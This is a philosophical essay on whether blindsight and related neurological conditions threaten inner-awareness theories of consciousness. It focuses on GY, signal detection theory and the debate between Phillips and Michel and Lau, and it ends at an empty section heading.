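# Blindsight, Anton Syndrome, Anosognosia and Split-Brain Confabulation as Tests of Inner-Awareness Theories of Consciousness

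## What inner-awareness theories claim and what would count against them

Inner-awareness theories of consciousness hold that a person who has an experience is always aware of the experience itself as well as of what it is an experience of. Someone who tastes a mango is aware of both the mango and tasting it. Inner awareness is a person's awareness of an experience they are having now. An experience here is a phenomenally conscious state, meaning there is something it is like for the person to be in it, as there is when they feel a pain, see a street or are in a bad mood.

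The idea is at least as old as Aristotle, who wrote that perceiving and thinking are always of something else, and of themselves only "on the side". Locke thought it impossible to perceive without perceiving that one does. Part of the idea's appeal is that it offers a natural explanation for why nobody asks people for evidence when they say they have a headache. On this view, having a headache already includes being aware of it.

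Four neurological conditions seem to pose problems for this picture. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, report seeing nothing in part of the visual field but still guess well above chance about things in it (blindsight). Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, discusses Anton syndrome, in which blind people, usually with damage to both occipital lobes at the back of the brain, claim that they can see. People with anosognosia are unaware of a deficit caused by brain damage or illness, and may, for instance, deny that a paralysed arm is paralysed. Split-brain patients, who have had their cerebral hemispheres surgically disconnected to control epilepsy, sometimes give a sincere but false explanation of something they have just done (confabulation).

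In all four conditions, what people say about themselves does not match what is going on in them. It is much harder to establish whether an experience ever occurs without awareness of it, or the awareness without the experience, and the answer depends on the details of the theories.

### Focal and peripheral awareness

In *What Is Inner Awareness?*, the philosopher Kriegel uses a jazz concert to illustrate the difference between focal and peripheral awareness. During the saxophone solo, he attends mainly to the saxophone. The piano, bass and drums still contribute to what the music is like for him, but he hears them less attentively. When the piano takes its solo, the saxophone drops into the background, and his awareness of it changes from focal to peripheral.

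Inner awareness can also be focal or peripheral. Someone who is anxious while eating a mango may, when attending to their own state, dwell on the taste, with the anxiety in the background, or on the anxiety, with the taste in the background. If the television news then takes all their attention, they may remain dimly aware of both the taste and the anxiety. In that case, all their inner awareness is peripheral, and only their awareness of the screen is focal.

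The news case matters because people spend most of the day attending to the world and very little of it attending to their experiences. If inner awareness required attention, the claim that it accompanies every experience would be false. According to Kriegel, philosophers who make this claim do so because they think peripheral inner awareness is present whenever attention is directed outward.

Peripheral inner awareness is hard to check. A viewer who stops to ask whether they were aware of the mango has turned their attention to the taste, so any awareness they now find is focal. Memory may help a little, but nobody can inspect the unattended state without attending to it. Gennaro (2007) accepts that some kind of peripheral awareness often accompanies focal consciousness, but rejects the specific thesis that attention to the world comes with a conscious, peripheral awareness of oneself. He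 has himself defended a view related to self-representationalism, so sympathizers with the general approach as well as its critics dispute the thesis.

### Every experience, some, or none

Kriegel sorts philosophers into three camps: those who believe that every experience involves inner awareness of it, those who believe that only some do, and those who regard inner awareness as a philosophers' invention. The first position is the universal claim. Giustina, in *Inner Acquaintance Theories of Consciousness*, states it exactly, using S for a subject and M for one of the subject's conscious states:

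> M is conscious only if S is aware of M.

She takes the relevant awareness to be as minimal as possible, requiring no attention, concepts, thought or inference. Theorists who want to explain consciousness usually add a stronger principle, that M is conscious *in virtue of* S's being aware of M. The stronger principle implies the weaker one, so a single clear case of an experience without inner awareness would refute both. The weaker principle does not imply the stronger one, because inner awareness might accompany every experience without being what makes it an experience.

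In *An Acquaintance Alternative to Self-Representationalism*, Giustina argues for the universal claim from the thought that an experience is always *for* someone. Hormone secretion goes on in a person without being present to them in any way, and so does subliminal perception, in which the visual system registers something too brief or faint to see consciously. Pains and tastes are present to the person, and she concludes that conscious states are states of which their subject is aware. She acknowledges that the debate ends in clashing intuitions about what a theory has to explain, and her argument offers little to persuade someone who does not share the starting thought.

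Fred Dretske denied that a person must be aware of a state for it to be conscious. He thought a conscious state is one that a person is conscious *with*, because it makes the person aware of the world. This view belongs with first-order representationalism, the theory that representing the world in the right way is enough for experience. Its defenders often appeal to the "transparency" of experience, meaning that people who try to attend to their experience of a tree seem to find only the tree. Ned Block is closer to the middle camp, since he thinks we may well have conscious states that we are unaware of. For the middle camp, a patient who had an experience without being aware of it would be interesting but would not count against their view.

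### Three accounts of the awareness

Higher-order thought theory, which David Rosenthal developed, explains inner awareness with two mental states. The first is a first-order state, which is about the world, such as a visual representation of a cup. The second is a thought that one is in that first-order state. The representation of the cup is conscious when one has a suitable thought about it and unconscious otherwise. If that thought also had to be conscious, it would need a further thought about it, and so on without end, so Rosenthal holds that it is unconscious in ordinary cases. In introspection, the thought becomes conscious because one has a further thought about it. Since a thought and the state it is about are distinct, each can occur without the other, and the thought can also describe the state wrongly. Giustina considers this the theory's main difficulty. She also doubts that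 an unconscious thought could explain the "for me" quality of experience, which people feel.

Self-representationalism, whose best-known defender is Kriegel, replaces the two states with one. When a person consciously sees a cup, a single state represents both the cup and itself, and its representation of itself is the inner awareness. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, use invented numbers to illustrate how the theory treats introspection. At first, a viewer's experience of a sunset devotes 80 per cent of their attention to the sunset and 20 per cent to seeing it. When the viewer turns reflective, the proportions reverse. No new mental state appears, and the existing one only redistributes attention. The theory comes in two versions. On one, the self-representation tries to detect what the experience is like. On the other, it determines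 what the experience is like, so that an experience feels reddish because it represents itself as reddish. An obvious worry about both is that something can represent itself without being conscious. The sentence "This sentence is written in English" represents itself, and nobody thinks it is conscious. Defenders have to explain what is special about mental self-representation, and Joseph Levine has argued that more representation of the ordinary sort is not enough.

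The inner acquaintance theory explains inner awareness as acquaintance rather than representation. Acquaintance, a notion that Bertrand Russell made popular, is a direct relation between a subject and a thing. The subject is not aware of the thing by being aware of something else, as when one learns from a wet pavement that it rained last night, and no causal process stands between the thing and the awareness. Unlike representation, acquaintance requires that its object exist. Giustina explains this by proposing that the experience is literally part or all of the state in which the subject is acquainted with it. She also suggests that people are primarily acquainted with their whole experience at a moment, such as the smell of cake together with hunger, pride and a train of thought, and with each element as part of that whole. The problem with the theory is that nobody knows how to give a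 physical account of acquaintance, which would occur only in conscious minds, whereas representation occurs throughout nature. Giustina replies that a special phenomenon may call for a special relation, which is reasonable but leaves the relation unexplained.

### From inner awareness to authority

First-person authority is the presumption that a person's sincere statements about their own present mental states are true. It is weaker than two older doctrines with which it is easily confused, infallibility and omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* defines infallibility as the impossibility of falsely believing that one is in a given mental state, and omniscience as the condition in which being in a mental state guarantees knowing that one is in it. Few philosophers now accept either without restriction. The entry gives the example of Kate, who believes that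 she resents her mother because her therapist wrongly tells her so. Her mistake is compatible with first-person authority, because a presumption can have exceptions.

Several philosophers have tried to derive some such privilege from inner awareness. Terry Horgan and Kriegel, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, reasoned that because having an experience already involves being aware of it, acquiring a belief about it "may involve little more than an act of shifting or redirecting attention". Giustina and Kriegel add an account of what happens when the belief is wrong. The following argument combines the two and is meant to establish only authority.

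1. Every experience involves its subject's inner awareness of it.
2. What an experience is like matches how inner awareness presents it.
3. To judge what an experience is like, a person need only turn their attention to it and apply a concept, such as "pain" or "seeing a cup".
4. People usually apply familiar concepts of this kind correctly.
5. So people's introspective judgements, their beliefs or verdicts about their own experiences, are usually true (from 1 to 4).
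6. A sincere statement about one's present experience expresses an introspective judgement.
7. So sincere statements about one's present experiences are usually true, and listeners do well to presume that they are (from 5 and 6).

The conclusion covers less than the authority people ordinarily grant one another. We also defer to others about what they believe, want and intend, and much of that is not experience. Kate might even be resentful without ever feeling it. An argument of this kind could at most establish authority about sensations, perceptions and felt moods.

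Premise 2 holds on the acquaintance theory, as Giustina develops it, and on the version of self-representationalism in which self-representation determines how things feel. Higher-order thought theorists cannot assume it, because on their account a thought about an experience is distinct from the experience. They would need a substitute, perhaps that such thoughts are accurate in most people most of the time. That is an empirical claim about how brains work, and brain damage could make such thoughts inaccurate in a particular patient.

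Premise 3 is open to the objection that attending to an experience may change it. Franz Brentano raised this difficulty in the nineteenth century, and Giustina's *Introspective Acquaintance* calls it the phenomenal modification problem. If the mango tastes different once the viewer looks away from the news and concentrates on the taste, the viewer's judgement may be true of the attended taste but false of the unattended one.

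Most of the known errors seem to bear on premise 4. In an example popularised by Rosenthal, a dentist drills into an anaesthetised tooth, and the patient first takes the sensation for a dull pain and later realises that it is only pressure. Giustina and Kriegel hold that the sensation need not have changed, and that the patient was aware of it all along but misclassified it. They distinguish attending to an experience, which involves no concepts, from judging *that* one has an experience of a certain kind, and they attribute the mistakes to the judging. They respond in the same way to Eric Schwitzgebel's doubts, for instance that most of us cannot say with any confidence whether a present emotion is felt in the body or partly in thought. They challenge critics of introspection to produce a case in which the error lies more plausibly in the awareness than in the classifying.

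One would hope to find such a case in a neurology ward, but the dental patient shows how hard it would be to recognise. Rosenthal reads the episode as evidence that an experience can differ from how it appears to its subject, through a failure in the awareness itself. The patient's words and behaviour are the same on both readings.

Barz, in *Infallibility, Acquaintance, and Phenomenal Concepts*, also challenges the link between awareness and judgement. He grants that people may have a special relation to their experiences, and that a small class of judgements about experience may be infallible, but he denies that the relation explains the infallibility. Some judgements verify themselves, because the conditions for making them guarantee that they are true. A standard example of self-verification is "I am now thinking that writing requires concentration", since thinking it makes it true without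 any need for inner awareness. Barz also warns against confusing the claim that the self-representation inside an experience cannot misrepresent that experience with the claim that a person's later judgement about it cannot be false, since the first could be true and the second false. Others attribute people's authority about their own experiences to social conventions about whose word counts instead.

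### From stimulus to explanation

The argument involves several steps that people merge in everyday talk. When a person sees a cup, reaches for it and tells a friend why, there are at least seven things to distinguish between the light reaching their eyes and the explanation.

1. The stimulus: light from the cup reaches the eye.
2. The first-order state: the visual system represents a cup on the left. Such a state may be conscious or unconscious.
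3. The experience: there is something it is like for the person to see the cup.
4. Inner awareness: the person is aware, usually peripherally, of this experience.
5. The introspective judgement: the person judges "I see a cup."
6. The report: the person says so, or presses a button that means "seen".
7. The explanation: the person says "I reached to the left because I saw the cup there."

The order of the links is not meant as an order in time. According to self-representationalism, links 3 and 4 are a single state. According to higher-order thought theories, a first-order state becomes an experience because a thought about it occurs, so link 4 explains link 3. The list names things that might turn out to fail separately, without assuming any particular theory.

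Not all behaviour depends on every link. The visual system's representation of the cup could guide the hand without help from a judgement about seeing it, so accurate reaching or pointing is evidence about link 2 but does not settle the others. An observer can record the stimulus, the movement, the report and the explanation, but has to infer the links between them.

There is some evidence that people can be aware of more than they can report. George Sperling flashed arrays of letters for 50 milliseconds. His subjects claimed to have seen all the letters but could name no more than half of them. Yet when a cue just after the flash directed them to one row, they could name the letters in that row, whichever row it was. Giustina concludes that they were aware of every letter but could not remember or attend to them all. The experiment alone does not rule out that the cue instead retrieved letters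 from a store that was unconscious until then. Even so, a failure at link 6 does not show a failure at link 3.

The last link is the most fragile. In a 1970s study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people said they preferred a product for its quality, though its position among the competing products appears to have driven their choice. They may still have been right about which product they preferred. Wilson later withdrew part of the original conclusion, accepting that people do have privileged access to those causes of their behaviour that are conscious. Either way, none of the three theories implies that people know what causes their behaviour, so a person could be aware of every experience they have and still be wrong about what made them act.

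### What the theories forbid

A theory rules out any combination of links that could not occur if the theory were true. The three theories rule out fewer combinations than one might expect.

| Combination | Higher-order thought theory | Self-representationalism | Inner acquaintance theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience without inner awareness of it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Inner awareness without the experience it is of | Not forbidden: the thought can occur without its object | Forbidden | Forbidden |
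| A false introspective judgement | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| A false report or a false explanation | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |

All three theories rule out the first combination because they all include the universal claim. Self-representationalism also rules out the second, because it holds that the awareness and the experience are one state. The acquaintance theory rules it out because a relation requires both of the things it relates. There is a long-running dispute over what higher-order thought theorists should say about a thought with no object, and whether the person who has it still has an experience.

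The third row is probably the most surprising. An introspective judgement is a further state that requires concepts, and a person can apply the wrong concept to an experience they are fully aware of. Even Giustina, who holds that there is no gap between how an experience appears and how it is, adds that a person in pain may judge that they have a tickle. A theory could rule out false judgements only if it identified the judgement with inner awareness and held that inner awareness never errs. Higher-order thought theory comes closest to identifying the two, since it holds that inner awareness is a thought and that introspecting consists in that thought becoming conscious, though it allows the thought to be wrong. The other two theories, at least in some versions, hold that inner awareness never errs, but they treat the judgement as a separate state.

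So a patient who says something false about their own experience does not refute an inner-awareness theory just by saying it. To refute the universal claim, a case must show that the patient has an experience and, at the same time, is not aware of it. The usual evidence that a patient has an experience is that they report it, but that report is also the usual evidence that they are aware of it. Mckilliam notes in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* that many people believe errors about consciousness are difficult or even impossible to detect, and that some authors would therefore drop introspection as evidence altogether.

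Defenders of the universal claim can therefore respond in two ways when a patient denies an experience. They can accept the denial, so that there is no experience for the patient to be aware of. Or they can say that the patient has the experience and is aware of it, but judges wrongly. Each time they give the second response, they concede that the patient's judgement was false even though inner awareness was present, which makes premise 4 of the argument for authority a little harder to believe. A philosopher who gave this response for every difficult patient could keep the universal claim whatever the clinical findings, but would have less and less reason to think that constant inner awareness is why we can trust people about their own minds.

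## Blindsight: correct answers without reported sight

In 1974 the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described a man, known as DB, with a lesion in the right primary visual cortex. Each side of this cortex processes the opposite half of the visual field, and DB said he saw nothing to the left of wherever he was looking. The experimenters flashed a light somewhere in that half and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but he did much better when he reached for it with a finger, especially with larger targets. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, he could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, at rates well above chance.

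According to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, Pöppel, Held and Frost found that patients who insisted they saw nothing in part of the visual field could guess where stimuli were in it. A year later, Weiskrantz named the phenomenon blindsight. These patients seemed to have a first-order visual state, and to use it deliberately, with no experience of seeing.

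DB's case is weak evidence for that conclusion. The philosopher Phillips notes in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that surgical clips in DB's brain have prevented anyone from mapping the lesion properly, and that DB later reported afterimages and seems to have regained some real sight. His ability to distinguish shapes also proved more limited on closer testing. He could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, and Weiskrantz concluded that he had been relying on the orientation of lines.

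### Asking for sight and asking for guesses

GY is the most studied blindsight patient. A traffic accident when he was eight destroyed his left primary visual cortex, except for a small part that serves the centre of gaze. He has said that he lost all vision to his right and that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts.

Clinicians confirm this kind of blindness by perimetry. The patient stares at a fixed point while lights appear at different places in the visual field, and presses a button on seeing one. Stoerig and Barth (2001) tested GY with a bright white patch about as large as a thumbnail looks at arm's length. He pressed the button a few times for patches near the centre and along the vertical midline, but reported nothing elsewhere on his right side.

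In a two-interval forced-choice test, the stimulus appears in either the first or the second of two short periods, and the subject must say which, guessing if necessary. Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (1997) flashed a small black disc three times during one of two 600-millisecond intervals, at various places in GY's blind field. When they told him where the disc would appear, he chose the correct interval on 98 and 97 per cent of trials at two places to the right of fixation, but reported being aware of the disc on 65 and 62 per cent.

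The figures support both sides of the dispute below. A man who is blind on his right side according to perimetry reported awareness on nearly two-thirds of trials and told the experimenters that he was "seeing a lot". But he was also almost always right when he reported no awareness. Even if all his errors at the first location fell on trials without reported awareness, he was right on at least 33 of every 35 such trials.

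### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, describes exactly how forced choices and yes/no questions place different demands on a person. Nerve cells fire even when nothing is there, so a blank screen produces some evidence for a light, and a faint light sometimes produces very little.

Suppose the evidence on each trial is a single number. It follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 on blank trials and 1.5 on trials with a light, and a standard deviation of 1 on both. The subject's sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 1.5. The subject says yes only when the evidence exceeds a level called the criterion. Suppose this subject is very cautious and sets it at 3.

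The evidence on a light trial exceeds 3 only when it is at least 1.5 standard deviations above its average, which happens about 7 per cent of the time. So the subject denies seeing the light on about 93 per cent of light trials, and reports seeing one on about 1 in 740 blank trials.

In a two-interval trial, the same subject gets two numbers, one from the light and one from the blank, and picks the interval with the larger. They are right whenever the light's number minus the blank's is above zero. That difference has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two numbers add. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, the chance of a correct answer is

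Φ(1.5/√2) = Φ(1.06) ≈ 0.86.

This calculation does not include the criterion. The table compares the cautious subject with a neutral one, whose criterion lies halfway between the two averages. Half of the yes/no trials are blank.

| | Neutral criterion (0.75) | Cautious criterion (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" when the light is there | 77% | 7% |
| Says "yes" when the screen is blank | 23% | 0.1% |
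| Correct on yes/no trials overall | 77% | 53% |
| Correct on two-interval trials | 86% | 86% |

An experimenter who scored only the percentage of correct answers would conclude that the cautious subject was nearly blind in one test and saw rather well in the other, although their vision was the same in both. Including blank trials can avoid this mistake, because sensitivity can be calculated from how often the subject says yes to lights and how often they say yes to blanks. Saying yes to 7 per cent of lights places the criterion 1.5 standard deviations above the average for lights, and saying yes to 0.1 per cent of blanks places it 3 above the average for blanks, so the averages must be 1.5 apart.

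Azzopardi and Cowey (1998) made this kind of measurement with GY. His criterion was 1.867 standard deviations above the neutral point in yes/no tests but close to neutral in two-interval tests. With a sensitivity of only 1, that yes/no criterion would lead him to say yes to about 9 per cent of lights, though he would still choose the right interval about 76 per cent of the time. Healthy people also become cautious when a stimulus is near the limit of what they can see, but few become as cautious as GY.

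The calculation shows that a person can answer "no" when a light is shown and still have usable evidence of it. The theory does not address whether that evidence is conscious.

### The case for degraded sight

Phillips thinks the visual evidence behind these correct answers is conscious. He proposes that GY and patients like him do see in the blind field, but that their vision there is so poor, and so unlike ordinary vision, that they set a strict criterion for calling it seeing. This explanation needs only one visual signal, plus the criterion that every account of yes/no answers needs, whereas the usual account of blindsight needs separate conscious and unconscious signals.

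His account predicts that patients will report awareness if something loosens their criterion. Stoerig and Barth seem to have done this by changing one word. They repeated their test with the same lights but told GY to press when he was "aware" of something instead of when he "saw" something. He now pressed across large parts of the field where he had just tested as blind. Weiskrantz had noticed the same thing in another patient, EY, whose visual field was almost complete when he only had to report being aware of a light entering it.

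Giving patients more response options can have a similar effect. In *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008), Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues tested a woman called GR by flashing letters in the damaged part of her visual field. Brogaard and Gatzia reproduce the counts in *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, but reject the study's conclusion. When GR could say only "seen" or "not seen", she chose "not seen" on 26 of 33 trials and answered correctly on 12 of those 26. When she could choose between a clear image, an almost clear image, a weak glimpse and nothing, she reported seeing nothing on only three trials, and was wrong on all three. Of the 18 images she called clear or almost clear, she got 15 right. The numbers are small, but they suggest that she had some degree of vision on many of the trials she had earlier called "not seen".

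A similar result from patient SL supports Phillips less than it first appears to. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016) found that when SL reported no experience at all on a four-step scale, she did no better than chance. But as Michel and Lau point out in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, she was at chance on four of the five tasks overall and reported awareness on more than half the trials. Her reported awareness therefore did not help her answer on those four tasks.

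Phillips also expects awareness and accuracy to rise together, since both depend on one signal, and they usually do. Zeki and ffytche (1998) asked GY to judge the direction of moving stimuli in blocks of 50 trials. In most blocks he either reported no awareness and performed at chance, or reported awareness and performed as well as that would predict. In a smaller group of blocks he reported no awareness but still beat chance. Other researchers have suggested that GY was bored in those blocks, or was trying to give the answers he thought the experimenters expected, and Phillips accepts that either could have made him cautious. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the original data cannot confirm them.

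If GY does see something, it is not much like ordinary sight. Alexander and Cowey (2010) found that he could name a patch as red or green almost perfectly when it appeared suddenly. When they uncovered it slowly, or had him open his eyes only after it had appeared, he could not tell the colours apart. With red and blue, his score fell from 92 per cent to 48 per cent, which is chance. He explained that the colours gave him feelings of different strength. Phillips concludes that GY probably experiences no colours, shapes or objects on his right, only a region that stands out from its surroundings or from what came before.

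GY's descriptions fit this. He compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background", and once said his awareness of some faint stimuli should score minus one or minus two. Complete unawareness has no degrees, so he was probably describing degrees of very dim awareness.

It is then easier to understand why he says no. Someone who has no experience of objects may be right to deny seeing any *thing*. His denial may also have less flattering explanations. GY has thought of himself as blind on that side since childhood, has taken part in long experiments at many laboratories, and has become famous because people believe he performs without awareness. Phillips thinks these pressures matter. They may, but one could also cite them to dismiss almost any denial by an experienced subject.

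Defenders of unconscious vision also argue that blindsight patients rarely act on things in the blind field unless someone prompts them. Phillips replies that people do not reach for what they do not think is there, so a strict criterion would make patients less likely to act on a stimulus as well as less likely to report it. He adds that a patient called TN, who had damage on both sides of the brain, walked down a corridor and avoided obstacles without help, though the case is controversial.

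Persaud and Cowey (2008) asked GY to say where a striped pattern had *not* appeared. At high contrast he picked the pattern's actual location 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as when they asked him to pick it (64 per cent). They argued that he would have avoided the location if he had been conscious of the pattern. But he might have followed the rule "choose the stronger side unless I see the pattern, and then choose the other". If his criterion for having seen the pattern was strict, he would almost never think he had seen it, and would keep choosing the side he was supposed to avoid.

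### Equal scores and unequal awareness

Michel and Lau accept that GY is conscious of some stimuli in his blind field, especially fast-moving ones with high contrast. Their argument depends on dim, colourless stimuli that are still or move slowly. They think a theory of blindsight has to explain these rare cases, and that success with the others counts for little.

Their main evidence comes from Persaud and colleagues (2011), who showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side so that he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. Boredom or a cautious temperament should have affected both sides, since the same man was tested on both in one experiment.

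Phillips answers arguments of this kind by pointing out that two people can get the same score by different means. Asked whether a traffic light is red, a colour-blind person can go by the position of the lamp, and a person who cannot see shapes can go by its colour. Similarly, GY may have done equally well on each side while having different experiences, and may have applied a strict criterion for reporting the stranger ones.

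Michel and Lau find this too convenient. Experiments with healthy observers suggest that people struggle to keep separate criteria for different locations. GY's reports also change when experimenters move a stimulus within his blind field or change its contrast, but his accuracy does not change to match. Phillips would have to say that the experience becomes more or less "visual" each time, and Michel and Lau ask what independent evidence there is for that. The question is fair, although results from healthy observers are an imperfect guide to a man whose vision differs so much between the two sides.

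Persaud's group also had GY bet on his answers. Wagering is meant to measure awareness without asking about it, on the theory that people who are aware of what they saw will bet more when they are right. In a 2007 experiment, GY gave the right answer on 70 per cent of trials but bet well on only 48 per cent. Critics point out that people who dislike losing money may bet low on answers they believe. The payoffs also made it best to bet high every time, so someone with no idea which answers were right could have bet perfectly. The 2011 version had a similar flaw.

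The 2011 results are nevertheless more informative. GY bet high as often on his blind side as on his good side, so he was probably not more afraid of losing on the blind side. But his high bets matched his correct answers less well there. Michel and Lau infer that he knew he was doing well in general but could not tell which answers were correct, even after years of such experiments. They argue that if his only trouble were that the experiences are unusual, he should have learned to use them, as people learn to use devices that turn images into sounds or touches.

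Phillips gives several reasons to doubt that bad betting shows a lack of experience. Healthy people's bets and confidence ratings also fall short of what their accuracy would allow, perhaps because information fades or picks up noise after the first decision. GY's bets seem to have tracked his accuracy to some extent even on the blind side, which would be odd if he experienced nothing there. A bet also expresses a judgement about whether an answer is right, and that judgement can be poor even when the experience behind the answer is real. For example, someone may see a bird clearly but be a bad judge of whether they have named it correctly.

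### Aware of what?

Some of the disagreement is about what a patient has to be aware of. In *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, Michel calls it a fallacy to treat awareness of something as awareness of the feature that the task is about. Michel gives the example of healthy people who have to say which way a briefly flashed set of stripes is tilted. They may notice a greyish blur in one interval and nothing in the other. This tells them that something was there, but it does not show that they consciously saw the tilt they have to report.

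Brogaard and Gatzia apply this kind of reasoning to GY's colours. They grant that he has a conscious feeling of something happening, and that the feeling varies with the colour. But they argue that he infers the colour from the feeling, much as a spectator at a match between Sweden and Denmark might see fans with blue and yellow face paint and infer that they are Swedish. They conclude that GY perceives colour unconsciously, and that the feeling gives him only indirect access to it.

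However, the spectator is aware of the face paint, which is all they use to sort the fans. If GY answers "red" because one patch stood out more strongly than another, he is also aware of what he uses. Phillips agrees that GY's visual system must have registered a difference in wavelength to produce the different feelings, so the remaining dispute is whether this registration amounts to perceiving colour. A patient who reliably answered correctly with no corresponding difference in experience would be a serious problem for Phillips's view. The closest evidence here is the poor match between GY's bets and his accuracy.

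### The shortfall for static stimuli

Michel has called an experiment by Azzopardi and Cowey (1997) perhaps the most successful demonstration of unconscious perception so far. The experiment relies on a rule that follows from the worked example. A person's sensitivity in a two-interval test should be √2 times their sensitivity in a yes/no test, because comparing two intervals gives them more information than judging one. A strict criterion should not affect this ratio, since the calculation of sensitivity already allows for it.

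GY's results followed the rule on his sighted side, and also on his blind side when the stimuli moved. But when the stimuli on his blind side were static, such as black and white stripes, he did better in the two-interval test than his yes/no answers predicted. He seemed to have information that he could use to choose between intervals but not to detect whether a stimulus was there. Yoshida and Isa (2015) found a similar discrepancy in monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex.

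Azzopardi and Cowey later proposed a simpler explanation. The calculation assumes the subject keeps the criterion in the same place from trial to trial. If it moves, or "jitters", the yes/no answers become noisier and sensitivity looks lower than it is. In the example above, suppose the criterion varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The apparent sensitivity falls from 1.5 to 1.5/√2, or about 1.06. The rule would then predict 77 per cent correct in the two-interval test, but the subject would still score 86 per cent, because choosing the larger of two numbers needs no criterion.

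Phillips adopts this explanation and suggests why GY's criterion would be unstable. People seem to keep a criterion steady by drawing on memories of similar judgements. GY relies on his sighted side in everyday life and has almost no practice in judging stationary objects on his blind side. Phillips admits that this is speculative.

Michel and Lau accept that the criterion jitters but think Phillips has the wrong reason. GY's criterion was stable for moving stimuli, even though there is no evidence that he uses motion on his blind side in daily life either. They propose that it was stable because he was conscious of the motion. Someone who sees the stimulus can simply say yes, whereas someone who sees nothing has to invent a policy for answering and keeps revising it. This explanation is neater than Phillips's and uses a difference that GY himself reports. However, it assumes that he has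 no experience of the static stimuli, so the jitter cannot independently establish this.

Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) reviewed the literature on healthy observers and found little reason to accept the √2 rule itself. Michel and Lau suspect that many reported violations come from poor estimates of yes/no sensitivity, and say that the 1997 experiment estimated it properly.

### Two kinds of criterion

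These arguments stem from a disagreement about what the criterion does. Phillips thinks it is a response criterion, which sets how much evidence a person needs before saying yes. Michel and Lau think there is also a perceptual criterion, a level that activity in the visual system must reach before the person experiences anything. This would explain why people don't have a faint experience of an elephant each time cells that respond to elephants fire when no elephant is there.

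Response criteria and perceptual criteria have the same effect on the figures. The cautious subject says yes to 7 per cent of lights. If the criterion of 3 is only a response criterion, they may have had a dim experience on the other 93 per cent of trials and chosen not to count it. If it is a perceptual criterion, they experienced nothing on those trials, and "no" was accurate. Either way, they would pick the right interval 86 per cent of the time, provided that activity below the criterion can still influence the choice. Witt and colleagues (2015) make the general point that signal detection measures cannot distinguish the two, so evidence for either must come from elsewhere.

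Michel and Lau give examples of criterion changes that do not seem to come from a change in strategy. In one illusion, two moving discs seem to pass through each other, but if a sound plays when they meet, they seem to bounce. The effect is measured as a change of criterion, even though the sound changes how the discs look. In mice, Jin and Glickfeld (2019) moved the criterion by raising or lowering the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex from one stimulus to the next. The switches were unpredictable and too quick for the animals to have adjusted their strategy.

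Phillips doubts that a perceptual criterion is a useful idea, and thinks that adding one loses the simplicity of his account. He also argues that changing an instruction from "see" to "aware", or adding answers to a scale, is much more likely to alter how people respond than what they experience. That seems right for the bright lights in Stoerig and Barth's test, unless GY's "awareness" was a hunch that something had happened. Michel and Lau favour the hunch explanation, and suggest that patients may learn to recognise a stimulus's effects on their own body, such as a slight eye movement, and so know that something appeared without seeing what it was.

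No test here is decisive. The experiments with illusions and mice show that a change of criterion can be a change in perception, but not that this explains GY's denials. The experiments with altered instructions show that some denials conceal awareness, but not that all do, and the tests that produced the 3 per cent figure used a different kind of stimulus. Michel and Lau also ask their opponents whether, if every criterion is by definition a response criterion, any pattern of results could show that two equally accurate performances differ in awareness. They fear that none could, in which case the definition would have settled the question in advance.

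### Eye measures in eight patients

Researchers can look for signs of awareness that do not depend on what the patient says. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025) recorded pupil size, blinks and microsaccades (tiny involuntary eye movements) in eight people with cerebral blindness (blindness from damage to the brain's visual pathways). In people with healthy vision, these measures change in characteristic ways when something appears in front of them.

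The researchers counted four of the patients as "blind aware", because they frequently reported seeing or sensing something in the blind field, and four as "blind unaware", because they did so on fewer than 10 per cent of trials. For stimuli in the blind field, the aware group showed weaker and shorter versions of the normal eye responses, while the unaware group as a whole showed none. The effect is modest, and a computer program used to detect blind-field stimuli from the eye measures did no better than chance for either group, though for one set of stimuli it did better with the aware group than the unaware.

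The most instructive patient was P4, a 63-year-old man. In the first version of the task he reported none of the targets in his blind field and seemed completely blind there. But his eyes responded to them, so the researchers interviewed him. He said he sometimes felt movement, vibration or something like static noise on that side, but had assumed it was random. They then asked him to press a key whenever he had such a sensation, even if he thought it was unrelated to the task. This time he responded to 54 per cent of the targets and never when there was no target. He was surprised to learn how well he had done.

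P4's case supports Phillips in one respect, because it shows that a score of zero can hide regular experiences. But P4 had not been cautious about weak evidence in quite the way the theory describes. He knew about the sensations but misjudged their cause, so he did not think the experimenters were asking about them. When he judged the orientation of targets he had sensed, he was right 34 times out of 54, slightly but significantly better than chance. He called these answers instinct or an "inspired guess". So he was aware that something had happened but perhaps did not experience its orientation, as in Michel's example of the stripes.

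The case of P5, a 72-year-old woman, suggests the opposite. Her blinks and microsaccades responded to stimuli in her blind field much as they did in her sighted field, but she reported only about a dozen experiences in the blind field. Kronemer and colleagues consider that her eyes may have been responding to unconscious processing. If so, eye measures alone cannot overrule a patient who denies an experience. But if she was really like P4, a better question might have led her to report the experiences.

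The study also did not directly test blindsight of the kind seen in GY. The researchers calculated blind-field accuracy only for patients who had reported a good number of the targets, so there is no way to know whether the unaware patients could have guessed correctly about targets they said they had not seen.

### Where the chain breaks

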